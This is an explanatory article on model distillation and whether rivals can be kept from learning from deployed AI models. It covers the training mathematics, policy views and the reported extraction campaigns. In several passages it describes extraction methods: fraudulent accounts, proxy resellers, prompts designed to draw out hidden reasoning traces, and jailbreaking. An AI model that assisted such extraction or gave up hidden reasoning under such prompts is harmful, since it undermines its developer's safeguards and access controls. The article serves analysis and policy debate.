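# Containing AI capabilities: can rivals be prevented from learning from deployed models?

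## Learning from a deployed model, and the ways to stop it

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI ability, by any route, from the developer that first reached it to others. One route is through the product itself. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their language models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The customer never holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who had them run the model without the developer. But the customer keeps the answers and can train another model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student.

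Most distillation is routine. The NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge that it is a legitimate and useful technique in the same advisory that accuses six Chinese companies of misusing it, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The dispute is about extraction campaigns, the large-scale, unauthorised collection of a model's outputs to train a competing model. Companies call such a campaign a "distillation attack", and some policy papers call it "adversarial distillation". Companies and governments can respond with model-level containment, which means measures applied to a model, its outputs or its users rather than controls on chips.

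### How a developer trains a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve these probabilities.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two phases of training a model. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet, and corrects its predictions. This teaches the model a broad range of facts and patterns. Post-training then refines the model, largely by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate particularly good solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable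 rewards, it attempts difficult problems, often with tools such as web search, and training reinforces the strategies that led to correct solutions.

Imitation needs good text, which a rival can get from someone else's model, but reinforcement learning needs the student model's own attempts. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, that generating those attempts takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them. CNAS stresses that borrowed text also improves the training a developer has to do for itself, because a model that has already imitated good solutions can solve more of the problems in the reinforcement stage.

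### What the student learns from

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, addressed a problem at Google, where the most accurate systems could be too slow and expensive to serve to many users. They trained a small model to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gave to every answer, including the wrong ones. In their example, an image classifier shown a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Those ratios contain information about how the teacher generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not.

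In symbols, a network computes a score $z_i$ for each possible output $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so that small probabilities count for more in training. The student's training then minimises the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities, both at the same temperature:

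$$L = -\sum_i P_{\text{teacher}}(i)\,\log P_{\text{student}}(i)$$

This quantity equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, plus a term that depends only on the teacher. Minimising either the quantity or the divergence therefore gives the same student. The divergence reaches zero only when the student's probabilities are identical to the teacher's.

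Training a small model to match a larger one's probabilities can make it much more accurate. On a test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. When the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, but only after they corrected its bias against answering "3". They chose the size of that correction by what gave the best results on the test set itself.

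A toy example shows what a student model loses when it gets only the teacher's text. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05, while the untrained student gives each a third. At temperature 1, a training step changes each of the student's scores in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability.

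| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the full probabilities | Push from the single word "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.33 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.28 | −0.33 |

When the student trains on the full probabilities, its score for Melbourne falls more than three times as fast as its score for Sydney, and training settles at 0.70 for Canberra, 0.25 for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne. The student therefore learns that Sydney is the likely mistake. Training on the single word "Canberra" lowers both wrong answers equally, and further training drives the student towards complete certainty. The student can't learn from that word that the teacher gave Sydney a probability of 0.25.

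A customer can recover the missing figures by asking repeatedly. If the software picks words at random according to the teacher's probabilities, a hundred answers will contain about seventy Canberras, twenty-five Sydneys and five Melbournes, and training on a sample like that pushes the student, on average, just as the full probabilities would. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, give the general version for whole answers. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a complete answer,

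$$-\sum_y P_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\log P_{\text{student}}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{teacher}}}\left[-\log P_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The sum on the left runs over every possible answer, and there are far too many to compute. The right side is an average over answers the teacher generates, which anyone with access to the model can collect.

In their machine translation experiments, Kim and Rush used a cruder shortcut, training the student on one high-probability translation per sentence from the teacher. For German and English, this translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability, but the student still did better than one trained on word-by-word probabilities. On their smaller Thai–English task, it did about as well. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. Hiding the probabilities therefore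 makes each answer less informative, but rivals can still train a model on the answers.

This text-based form is the one that matters for deployed models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SODA* that a customer of GPT-5 or Claude gets only text, not the probabilities or internal states behind it, so the standard method is to fine-tune the student on the returned answers. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" would be a better name for this. Companies that own both the teacher and the student still use the 2015 form. Google trained the smaller models in the Gemma 2 family this way (*Gemma 2*, 2024). The Chinese developer DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trains separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then merges them into one by matching their full probabilities.

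Chen and colleagues name two weaknesses of training on text alone, besides the lost probabilities. The student sees only good answers, so it never sees its own typical errors marked as errors. It also practises continuing from the teacher's flawless openings, but in use it must continue from its own, so an early slip can grow over a long answer. Their remedy, which takes few resources, is to collect the untrained student's answers to the same prompts and train it to prefer the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, this matched or beat the best existing methods in 15 of 16 settings. The students were small (3 to 14 billion parameters) and the prompts were chat conversations, so the result may not carry over to a rival's largest model. But it does suggest that researchers can reduce the handicap of having only text.

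Whether a student can overtake its teacher is less settled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a drawback of distilling through an API that the teacher's ability limits the student's. Lambert points to a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and he credits much of that to distillation from Opus, though he is interpreting Anthropic's training as an outsider. Still, the limit seems most plausible for a student that learns only from the teacher's text, and a serious competitor would add its own data and reinforcement learning.

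### Four uses of a stronger model

CNAS distinguishes four ways a developer can use a stronger model's outputs. The simplest is synthetic data, where the developer writes prompts, collects the stronger model's answers and trains a new model on the pairs. The choice of prompts determines which skills the new model learns, so a company whose model is weak at debugging can ask for debugging examples. Lambert calls synthetic data arguably the most useful tool researchers have for improving models day to day.

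A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model very little, whereas the trace lays out a method that the student can imitate. Developers usually hide the full traces for this reason. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading developers, describes collectors who assemble sets of prompts, answers and traces at scale. These collectors write prompts designed to draw out the hidden traces. A trace may not show how the teacher model actually reached its answer, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) cautions against assuming that it does.

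In data cleaning, the stronger model (the teacher) filters duplicates, junk and subtle errors out of material that the developer already has. Lambert believes that most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, in which a great many tokens are processed to get a few good ones. The teacher may only mark each document to be kept or dropped, in which case the student trains on text that the teacher didn't write.

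In reinforcement learning, a teacher model's text cannot replace the student's own attempts, but the teacher can grade them. The student writes an answer, the stronger model judges it, and the judgement becomes the reward. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, as CNAS notes, but judging whether someone has moved an entire codebase to another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable grader. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a related procedure for a teacher that supplies only text. The student produces a group of answers to each prompt, and feedback based on the teacher's own responses guides the next update. A grader that explains its criteria also reveals reasoning, which the Frontier Model Forum considers another target for extraction.

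All four have ordinary, authorised uses. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller versions that anyone can download, and OpenAI has offered its business customers tools for distilling its models into custom ones. Lambert's team used synthetic data heavily for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute. These cases differ from an extraction campaign in permission and purpose, and a provider can't see either in a single request.

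### The other routes

A rival cannot obtain a whole model through distillation. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained to senators in April 2026 that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training, but the developer must still run the larger process (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Abilities also spread in other ways, and model-level containment addresses few of them.

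- Stolen weights. A thief who copies the weights has the model itself, without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, which makes the theft awkward but possible. The defence is computer security and the vetting of staff. Limits on what customers can ask do nothing here.
- Open weights. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Containment can act up to the day of release; afterwards there is no account to close and no answer to alter. This route also extends the reach of distillation, since, as CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model.
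- Published research. DeepSeek's report on V4 tells every reader, competitors included, how the company merges its specialist models. Measures on a model's outputs have no bearing on what its makers choose to publish.
- Moving staff. A training technique may fit in a single sentence, and researchers carry such sentences in their heads from one employer to the next. Theft can move the same knowledge: Toner cites an intruder who reached OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023. Containment of the model touches neither.
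- Independent discovery. Toner insists that Chinese scientists are genuinely innovative and that a policy which assumes otherwise would be mistaken. A rival that works something out for itself needs no access to anyone's model. At most, withholding a product could conceal from rivals that the thing is possible at all.

So even if distillation were completely prevented, a rival would lose only the progress that it gets from distillation and couldn't make up by these other means.

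### Preventing, detecting, delaying, deterring

People who disagree about whether containment works often have different aims in mind. The most demanding aim is prevention, which means that the rival does not acquire the ability from the model at all. Lambert's judgement that fully restricting distillation "seems almost impossible" is about this aim. A developer could come close to prevention by selling no access, or by refusing anything that resembles a training query, but Toner warns that clamping down on misuse is likely to affect legitimate customers too.

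Detection means recognising a campaign and, ideally, identifying who is behind it. Detection alone does not prevent learning, because a developer may find the pattern only after the other side has stored millions of answers. Detection is also difficult because each technique in the Frontier Model Forum's brief has benign uses as well. Its success is hard to measure because, as CNAS notes, the published figures cover only the campaigns that companies detected and disclosed.

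Delaying rivals is a less demanding goal than preventing them from learning at all. Delay is measured by the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a follower's model. A defence that every determined rival eventually gets around may still lengthen that time if it makes answers more expensive to collect or less useful to train on. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' responses so that the collector gains less from them. Their other two recommendations, closer monitoring and sharing intelligence between companies, help with detection.

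A government can try to deter a company from extracting a model's abilities by threatening sanctions or prosecution. For this to work, the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure has to exceed what the company expects to gain. CNAS separates its proposals for deterrence from those for detection, but deterrence depends on detection because a government can't punish an offender it hasn't identified. Deterrence could succeed even where technical defences are weak, but it could fail despite excellent detection if the offender is beyond the reach of any court or sanction that it fears.

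These aims sometimes conflict. Closing a suspicious account at once stops the operator from collecting more answers through it, but also alerts the operator, who can open another account and change tactics. Leaving the account open for a few weeks might produce the evidence for a prosecution, but lets the operator keep collecting answers in the meantime.

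## Three views on whether containment can work

Most American participants in this debate want developers to find and close fraudulent accounts, but they disagree about how much that can achieve and what else governments should do to contain capabilities. One camp thinks containment works well enough if companies and governments make extraction harder. Another thinks nobody can separate ordinary use of a model from learning from it, and that trying will do more harm than good. A third expects capabilities to spread anyway and wants to use whatever delay containment provides.

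### Raising the price of extraction

Anthropic, OpenAI, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, a think tank) hold the first view. So does the White House, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set it out in April 2026 in a memorandum, NSTM-4. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and extraction cheaply gives them some of what those chips would have produced.
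2. A model trained on extracted answers is unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model that wrote them.
3. Companies extract because it costs them very little, so better defences and real penalties would change their behaviour.
4. **Therefore** American companies and the US government should raise the cost, and soon, while there is still a lead to protect.

Export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, according to CNAS, and extraction is one way its developers cope. When a Chinese company has Claude write its training text, the computation runs on American machines, which leaves the company's own chips free for other work. Extraction also gets around the security American developers have built to protect their model weights.

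Anthropic goes further in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it argues that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories is a reason to keep chip controls. Some observers take that progress as proof that the controls don't work. Anthropic replies that the progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and that extraction on this scale itself requires advanced chips.

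In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, an essay giving their personal views, Wildeford and Bearman accept that Chinese companies make genuine advances. But they worry that Washington will overestimate China if it treats everything those companies release as independent work. They compare the situation to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in producing long-range missiles, and planned badly as a result.

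The argument about safeguards is that a student model may not pick them up. American developers build systems to stop their models from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, but a rival that collects answers about coding has no particular reason to collect the refusals too. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) quotes a stronger claim from Kratsios, that extraction lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

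Wildeford and Bearman add that a capable Chinese model with weak safeguards could indirectly lead an American developer to release a risky model. Several AI companies decide whether to release a model by asking how much danger it would add to what people can already get, and a risky American model adds less if the Chinese one is already available. They also cite research by another think tank showing that Russian military developers adapt Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. Abilities taken from an American model could therefore reach armies that never queried it.

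IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues from incentives that stronger deterrence could be enough. The accused companies presumably knew that they were breaking the providers' terms of service, and went ahead because the likely penalty was trivial compared with what they gained. Detection alone doesn't change that incentive. The proxy services that resell access have even less reason to stop, since their revenue grows with the volume they sell. IAPS therefore wants the government to supplement the providers' own defences with penalties, including restrictions on trade with the companies responsible.

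CNAS treats containment as a coordination problem. A developer sees only the traffic on its own systems. A cloud company that resells the developer's model sees the rest, but has promised its customers privacy. The government can punish offenders, but lacks the companies' detailed view. CNAS concludes that the companies must share warning signs with one another, and the government must punish the customers and middlemen the companies identify. The White House plan has similar parts. Defense One (2026) reports that Kratsios promised to share intelligence with companies, develop best practices with them and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He tied this to an earlier White House plan to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

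The urgency comes from the prospect of AI that speeds up AI research. A developer with better coding models can build its next model faster, so extracting an ability also helps a rival develop its next model. CNAS notes that the Chinese company MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of extraction, already describes M2.7 as its first model to assist in its own training. If this feedback grows stronger, a lead of a few months could matter far more than it does now.

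Holders of this view differ on how much extraction contributes. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, citing Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. CNAS infers the value of extraction from the fact that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market have invested heavily in it, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't work. But CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can measure the gain precisely. IAPS acknowledges disagreement about how serious the threat is and bases its argument on precaution.

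The commercial version of the argument needs less evidence of technical success. Kratsios himself says that the copies don't match the full abilities of the originals, but weaker copies can still undercut the originals on price. IAPS cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, which they must recover from customers. A company that avoided part of that spending can charge less or give its model away. OpenAI made the political case in a February letter to lawmakers, quoted by Newsday, saying that China should not advance "autocratic AI" by "appropriating and repackaging American innovation".

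### Why the line may not hold

The second view is a set of arguments from people with quite different goals. Lambert wants to protect open research and to have American companies secure their models. Kevin Xu, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that stopping extraction would keep China behind. Chinese officials reject the accusation altogether.

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert begins by objecting to the phrase "distillation attack". He thinks some Chinese laboratories are hacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into revealing what its developer meant to hide), and that stopping them matters. But he argues that the phrase blames distillation itself, a training method nearly everyone in the field uses, and he would call the conduct jailbreaking or abuse instead. He has seen vocabulary shape policy before, in the dispute over "open source" and "open weight", where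 most people ended up saying "open models" and few could explain the difference.

He then asks what a rule against distillation would cover. Suppose a team has GPT write a first batch of examples and uses them to train a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. The team then runs many documents through the small model and trains another model from scratch on the result. If the rule counts that last model as distilled from GPT, it would cover models that were never trained on text GPT wrote, but if it doesn't, a company could avoid the rule by putting an extra model in the middle.

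Terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model to build a competing one, but Lambert says that companies have mostly not enforced this clause. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting corporate accounts over it. Researchers used to worry about losing access, but then spent years building public datasets and models in this grey area.

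He fears harm from a bill in Congress, a push for executive action, and congressional scrutiny of American companies that build on Chinese models. He expects legal risk and paperwork that a large company can absorb but a small open-source project can't, rather than an outright ban on open models. If Chinese open-weight models became too risky to use, Western academics and small companies would lose tools they couldn't immediately replace. Building replacements that people adopt takes at least six months, and by then many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects.

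Chinese companies would probably keep extracting capabilities from deployed models despite a crackdown. Lambert compares extraction to copyright, where Chinese makers of image and video models take liberties that no American competitor would risk. A crackdown could therefore burden those who obey it while having little effect on the companies it targets.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) more directly disputes that distillation is the main driver of Chinese AI progress, and that cutting it off would slow that progress substantially. It does accept that synthetic data from leading models gives a student model an efficient start in reasoning.

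Xu (2026) visited most of China's leading laboratories, including the three that Anthropic accused, and wrote about the visit in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnected. He attributes extraction to a shortage of data. A laboratory inside a large technology company can train on data the parent collects. Xiaomi's laboratory can use data from the company's devices, for example, and ByteDance's can use video. Independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have no such parent. They also can't easily buy good data, because China has no equivalent of the American vendors that pay software engineers and consultants to write and grade training examples. One team told Xu's group that it had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the trouble.

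Xu argues that some laboratories extract because they lack data, which he sees as a market problem. The data business has low margins and few barriers to entry, and he says the shortage is far easier to solve than building the machines that make advanced chips. If extraction stopped, demand for data would create the missing industry, and the laboratories would suffer "a temporary setback". For the same reason, he thinks delaying or restricting the release of the strongest American models would change little.

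Xu also suggests that allowing some extraction may be reasonable for someone who wants to keep a competitor behind. In his view, a student model can't surpass its teacher, but the people building it can, and they might do so sooner if they had to work things out for themselves. Lambert puts the argument more strongly, saying that companies addicted to distillation would never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. He compares this to the argument that denying a rival advanced chips gives it a reason to learn to make them.

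Xu and CNAS both note that China's data industry is underdeveloped. CNAS counts this as evidence that Chinese developers may depend on extraction. Xu agrees, at least about the independent laboratories, but expects them to replace what they would lose if extraction were blocked.

Some newer evidence bears on his division between the two kinds of laboratory. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* lists the six companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accused in their September 2026 advisory. Five of them (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) are on Xu's list of independents. The sixth, Alibaba, is a large technology company with plenty of its own data. Xu had allowed that such companies might also use extraction, but argued that they would need it much less.

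China's government defends distillation as a technique. The day after the advisory appeared, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called distillation a neutral method used by AI companies around the world, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson also called the accusation groundless, accused Washington of trying to monopolise computing power and data, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry rejected the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

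One of these defences denies that the campaigns happened as described, and the other says that distillation is normal anyway. The second doesn't obviously answer Anthropic, which also distils its own models and complains about false accounts and forbidden access. But the longer version of the statement, in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, does address access. The spokesperson accuses certain American companies of abusing their dominant position by writing overly broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements, and says that the allegations seem calculated to justify those terms. On this account, Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China is the unfair act. The spokesperson also objects to security agencies taking up the cause of individual companies, and argues that distillation helps developing countries close the gap.

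An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets NSTM-4 similarly. It takes Kratsios's phrase "broad and beneficial diffusion" of AI to mean diffusion on terms that suit the United States.

### The charge of inconsistency

The ministry also accuses the United States of double standards, and American critics make versions of the same charge. The broadest version is that developers trained the leading models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, and now object when someone trains on what the models write. One reader commented under Wildeford and Bearman's essay, "Seeing robbers being robbed, should we weep or laugh?" By this reasoning, if anyone may learn from text without the author's permission, then Moonshot may learn from Claude's answers, and if permission is necessary, American developers needed it too.

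A developer can reply that its customers agreed to a contract and that the extractors used false identities to get around it. That is a real difference, but it won't satisfy an author who never agreed to anything.

A second version concerns what American companies do to each other. During the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil other companies. When the lawyer asked whether that was a yes, he said, "Partly." Lambert, who quotes the exchange, thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely done some distillation from Claude, GPT or Gemini too.

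American companies also build on Chinese models. Lambert says that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Newsday reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building a new product on a model from Moonshot. These cases differ from extraction because the Chinese developers had published the weights for others to use. But Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of extraction. If Anthropic is right, some of the ability in Anysphere's product may have originally come from Claude.

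Whether the charge succeeds depends partly on how adversarial distillation is defined. CNAS defines it as large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, for the benefit of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. xAI falls outside that definition whatever it did to OpenAI, because it is American. IAPS's criterion is intent to extract abilities in violation of the provider's terms, without making the corresponding investment, which could cover an American company as easily as a Chinese one. CNAS wrote its definition narrowly to focus on national security, and it also wants sanctions to spare legitimate research, but a narrow definition makes it easier for Beijing to say that companies are being accused because they are Chinese.

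Inconsistency becomes a practical problem when American officials ask other governments for help or try to write a rule that punishes Moonshot but not xAI, though it doesn't weaken a technical defence.

### Using the time that containment buys

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks foundational technologies always spread. He notes in *Containment for AI* (2024) that Europe had a single printing press when Gutenberg built his in the 1440s and about 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical one, and the world now has more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman considers nuclear weapons "at best a very partial and uneasy exception", because thousands of warheads remain and there have been near-accidents.

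He still calls containment "the only answer", but he means something much broader than keeping an ability from a rival, and says he isn't talking about geopolitics. His containment includes regulation, licensing, technical safety work and international treaties to keep people in control of a technology that will be everywhere. The history he presents supports the claim that AI will spread, and his programme is mostly about how to live with its spread.

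Toner's version is more precise. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an essay from 2025, argues against trying to deny dangerous AI to terrorists and criminals indefinitely. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. The best model costs more to train every year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it.
2. The danger from a terrorist or hacker depends on a given level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. It doesn't depend on having the best model in the world.
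3. A policy of permanent denial would therefore have to watch more and more people with less and less equipment, becoming more intrusive and less effective each year.
4. Defenders can see a dangerous ability at the frontier before it becomes widely available.
5. **Therefore** governments should treat the period in between as an "adaptation buffer", and use it to prepare.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology hasn't developed that way, but AI has. She writes that it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks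 Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable to some degree only because bombs need enriched uranium.

Some simple mathematics shows how a higher price becomes a delay. Suppose that an ability costs $C$ to reproduce today, that the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, and that a group has a budget of $B$, which is less than $C$. The group can afford the ability after

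$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln r}$$

years. If containment multiplies the cost by $k$, the wait grows by $\ln k / \ln r$. To take invented numbers, let the cost start at $100 million and fall to a third each year. A group with $1 million then waits about 4.2 years. Doubling the cost adds about seven and a half months, and multiplying it by ten adds about two years. The added time is the same for every group that couldn't afford the ability to begin with. But a company rich enough to pay the higher price immediately loses money and no time at all, which is one reason why an argument about terrorists doesn't transfer directly to DeepSeek.

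Toner sketches how governments could use the buffer to prepare for cyberattacks and biological attacks, though she says she isn't an expert in either field. For cyberattacks, they could help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and get new AI-based defences into common software before attackers have equivalent tools. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens.

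She also wants to lengthen the buffer, which brings her closer to the first camp than her title suggests. She supports "limited, targeted" efforts to delay wide availability, and values the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before comparable open ones appear. Better forecasting also helps, because defenders can start earlier if they know an ability is coming. In 2025 she thought the buffer for one threat had already begun, since models seemed close to helping novices create known pathogens.

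Toner doesn't promise that this will work. She wouldn't like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. Her argument also covers only misuse, not AI systems that escape human control or attempts to slow a country's progress at the frontier. She finds chip controls much more realistic for that last purpose, because the leading developers need enormous computing clusters.

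In Senate testimony a year later, Toner said that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies at the frontier but is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so quickly. She said it was unclear how much distillation matters and how feasible it is to defend against. She warned that policies aimed only at distillation "could easily end up being harmful on net" if they restricted how American companies sell their products or took staff away from detecting Chinese cyberattacks. She preferred measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence and improving cybersecurity.

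Part of her advice to the senators fits the buffer argument, though she didn't present that argument to them. She asked for more disclosure from the leading developers, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and data on how far AI has automated their research. A government can't prepare for an ability it doesn't know exists. She also warned against using intellectual property as an excuse to withhold this information, and argued that most of it could be shared without helping competitors.

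Others reach similar conclusions from different starting points. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They also want work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics expects AI security to eventually resemble fraud prevention, with constant monitoring and hardening of systems already in use.

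### Where the views part

The disagreement about dependence is partly about what would happen if extraction stopped. Even if extraction explains much of a Chinese model's ability today, its developer might replace the lost data within a year, or might fall steadily further behind. Xu's position requires the dependence to be strong enough to hold a laboratory back while it lasts, but weak enough that the laboratory recovers when it ends. Both can be true if the laboratory could do without extraction but won't give it up while it remains cheap.

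Technical feasibility depends on whether a developer can make its answers less useful for training a student model without making them less useful to customers. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards of this kind, but a customer who pays for a clear explanation wants much the same text as a rival does.

Identifying unauthorised distillation is also difficult. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Newsday that separating it from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", though he thought cooperation between laboratories could help. CNAS notes that intermediaries can disguise the customer, the payment and the location, but still have to send the model a readable prompt. A company may therefore be able to recognise an extraction campaign from the prompts without knowing who is responsible.

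The law has to reach that company too. Lambert expects Chinese developers to ignore American penalties. Wildeford and Bearman expect sanctions to hurt developers, and especially their executives, because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance do a lot of business outside China. Each prediction could be right for different companies.

Different containment measures burden different people. Identity checks inconvenience ordinary customers, restrictions on Chinese open models hurt Western researchers, and withholding a model costs its developer sales. Someone who thinks extraction is transferring a decisive advantage to China will accept much of this burden. Lambert, who doubts that the transfer is so large, may consider even a modest burden on open research too much.

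The three views differ most on the value of delay. If AI soon begins to accelerate its own development, a six-month delay could decide who stays ahead, and the first camp would be right to make large sacrifices for it. For Toner's purposes, the value of those six months depends on what defenders manage to build in that time. If Xu is right, a Chinese laboratory might use the same six months to learn how to advance without relying on a rival's models.

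## How much rival developers have gained from American models

How much a Chinese developer would lose if extraction stopped depends on how much it gains now. The public evidence about that gain is mostly counts of exchanges, each made up of one request to a model and the model's reply. The counts come from the American companies that own the models, and those companies have a commercial interest in how lawmakers interpret the counts.

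### The accusations, and who makes them

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, as Liu recounts in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). A House of Representatives committee concluded the same year that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1 from OpenAI's models. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, quoted that finding in testimony to the committee the following April.

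In a February 2026 memo to the committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, reports that OpenAI traced most of the hostile activity to China and a little to Russia. Also in February, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning traces. CNAS, which cites the figure, notes that Google didn't explicitly name a culprit.

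In its February post, Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use, while Moonshot also wanted examples of a model operating a computer and interpreting images. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and rewrite responses on politically sensitive subjects so that they would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans.

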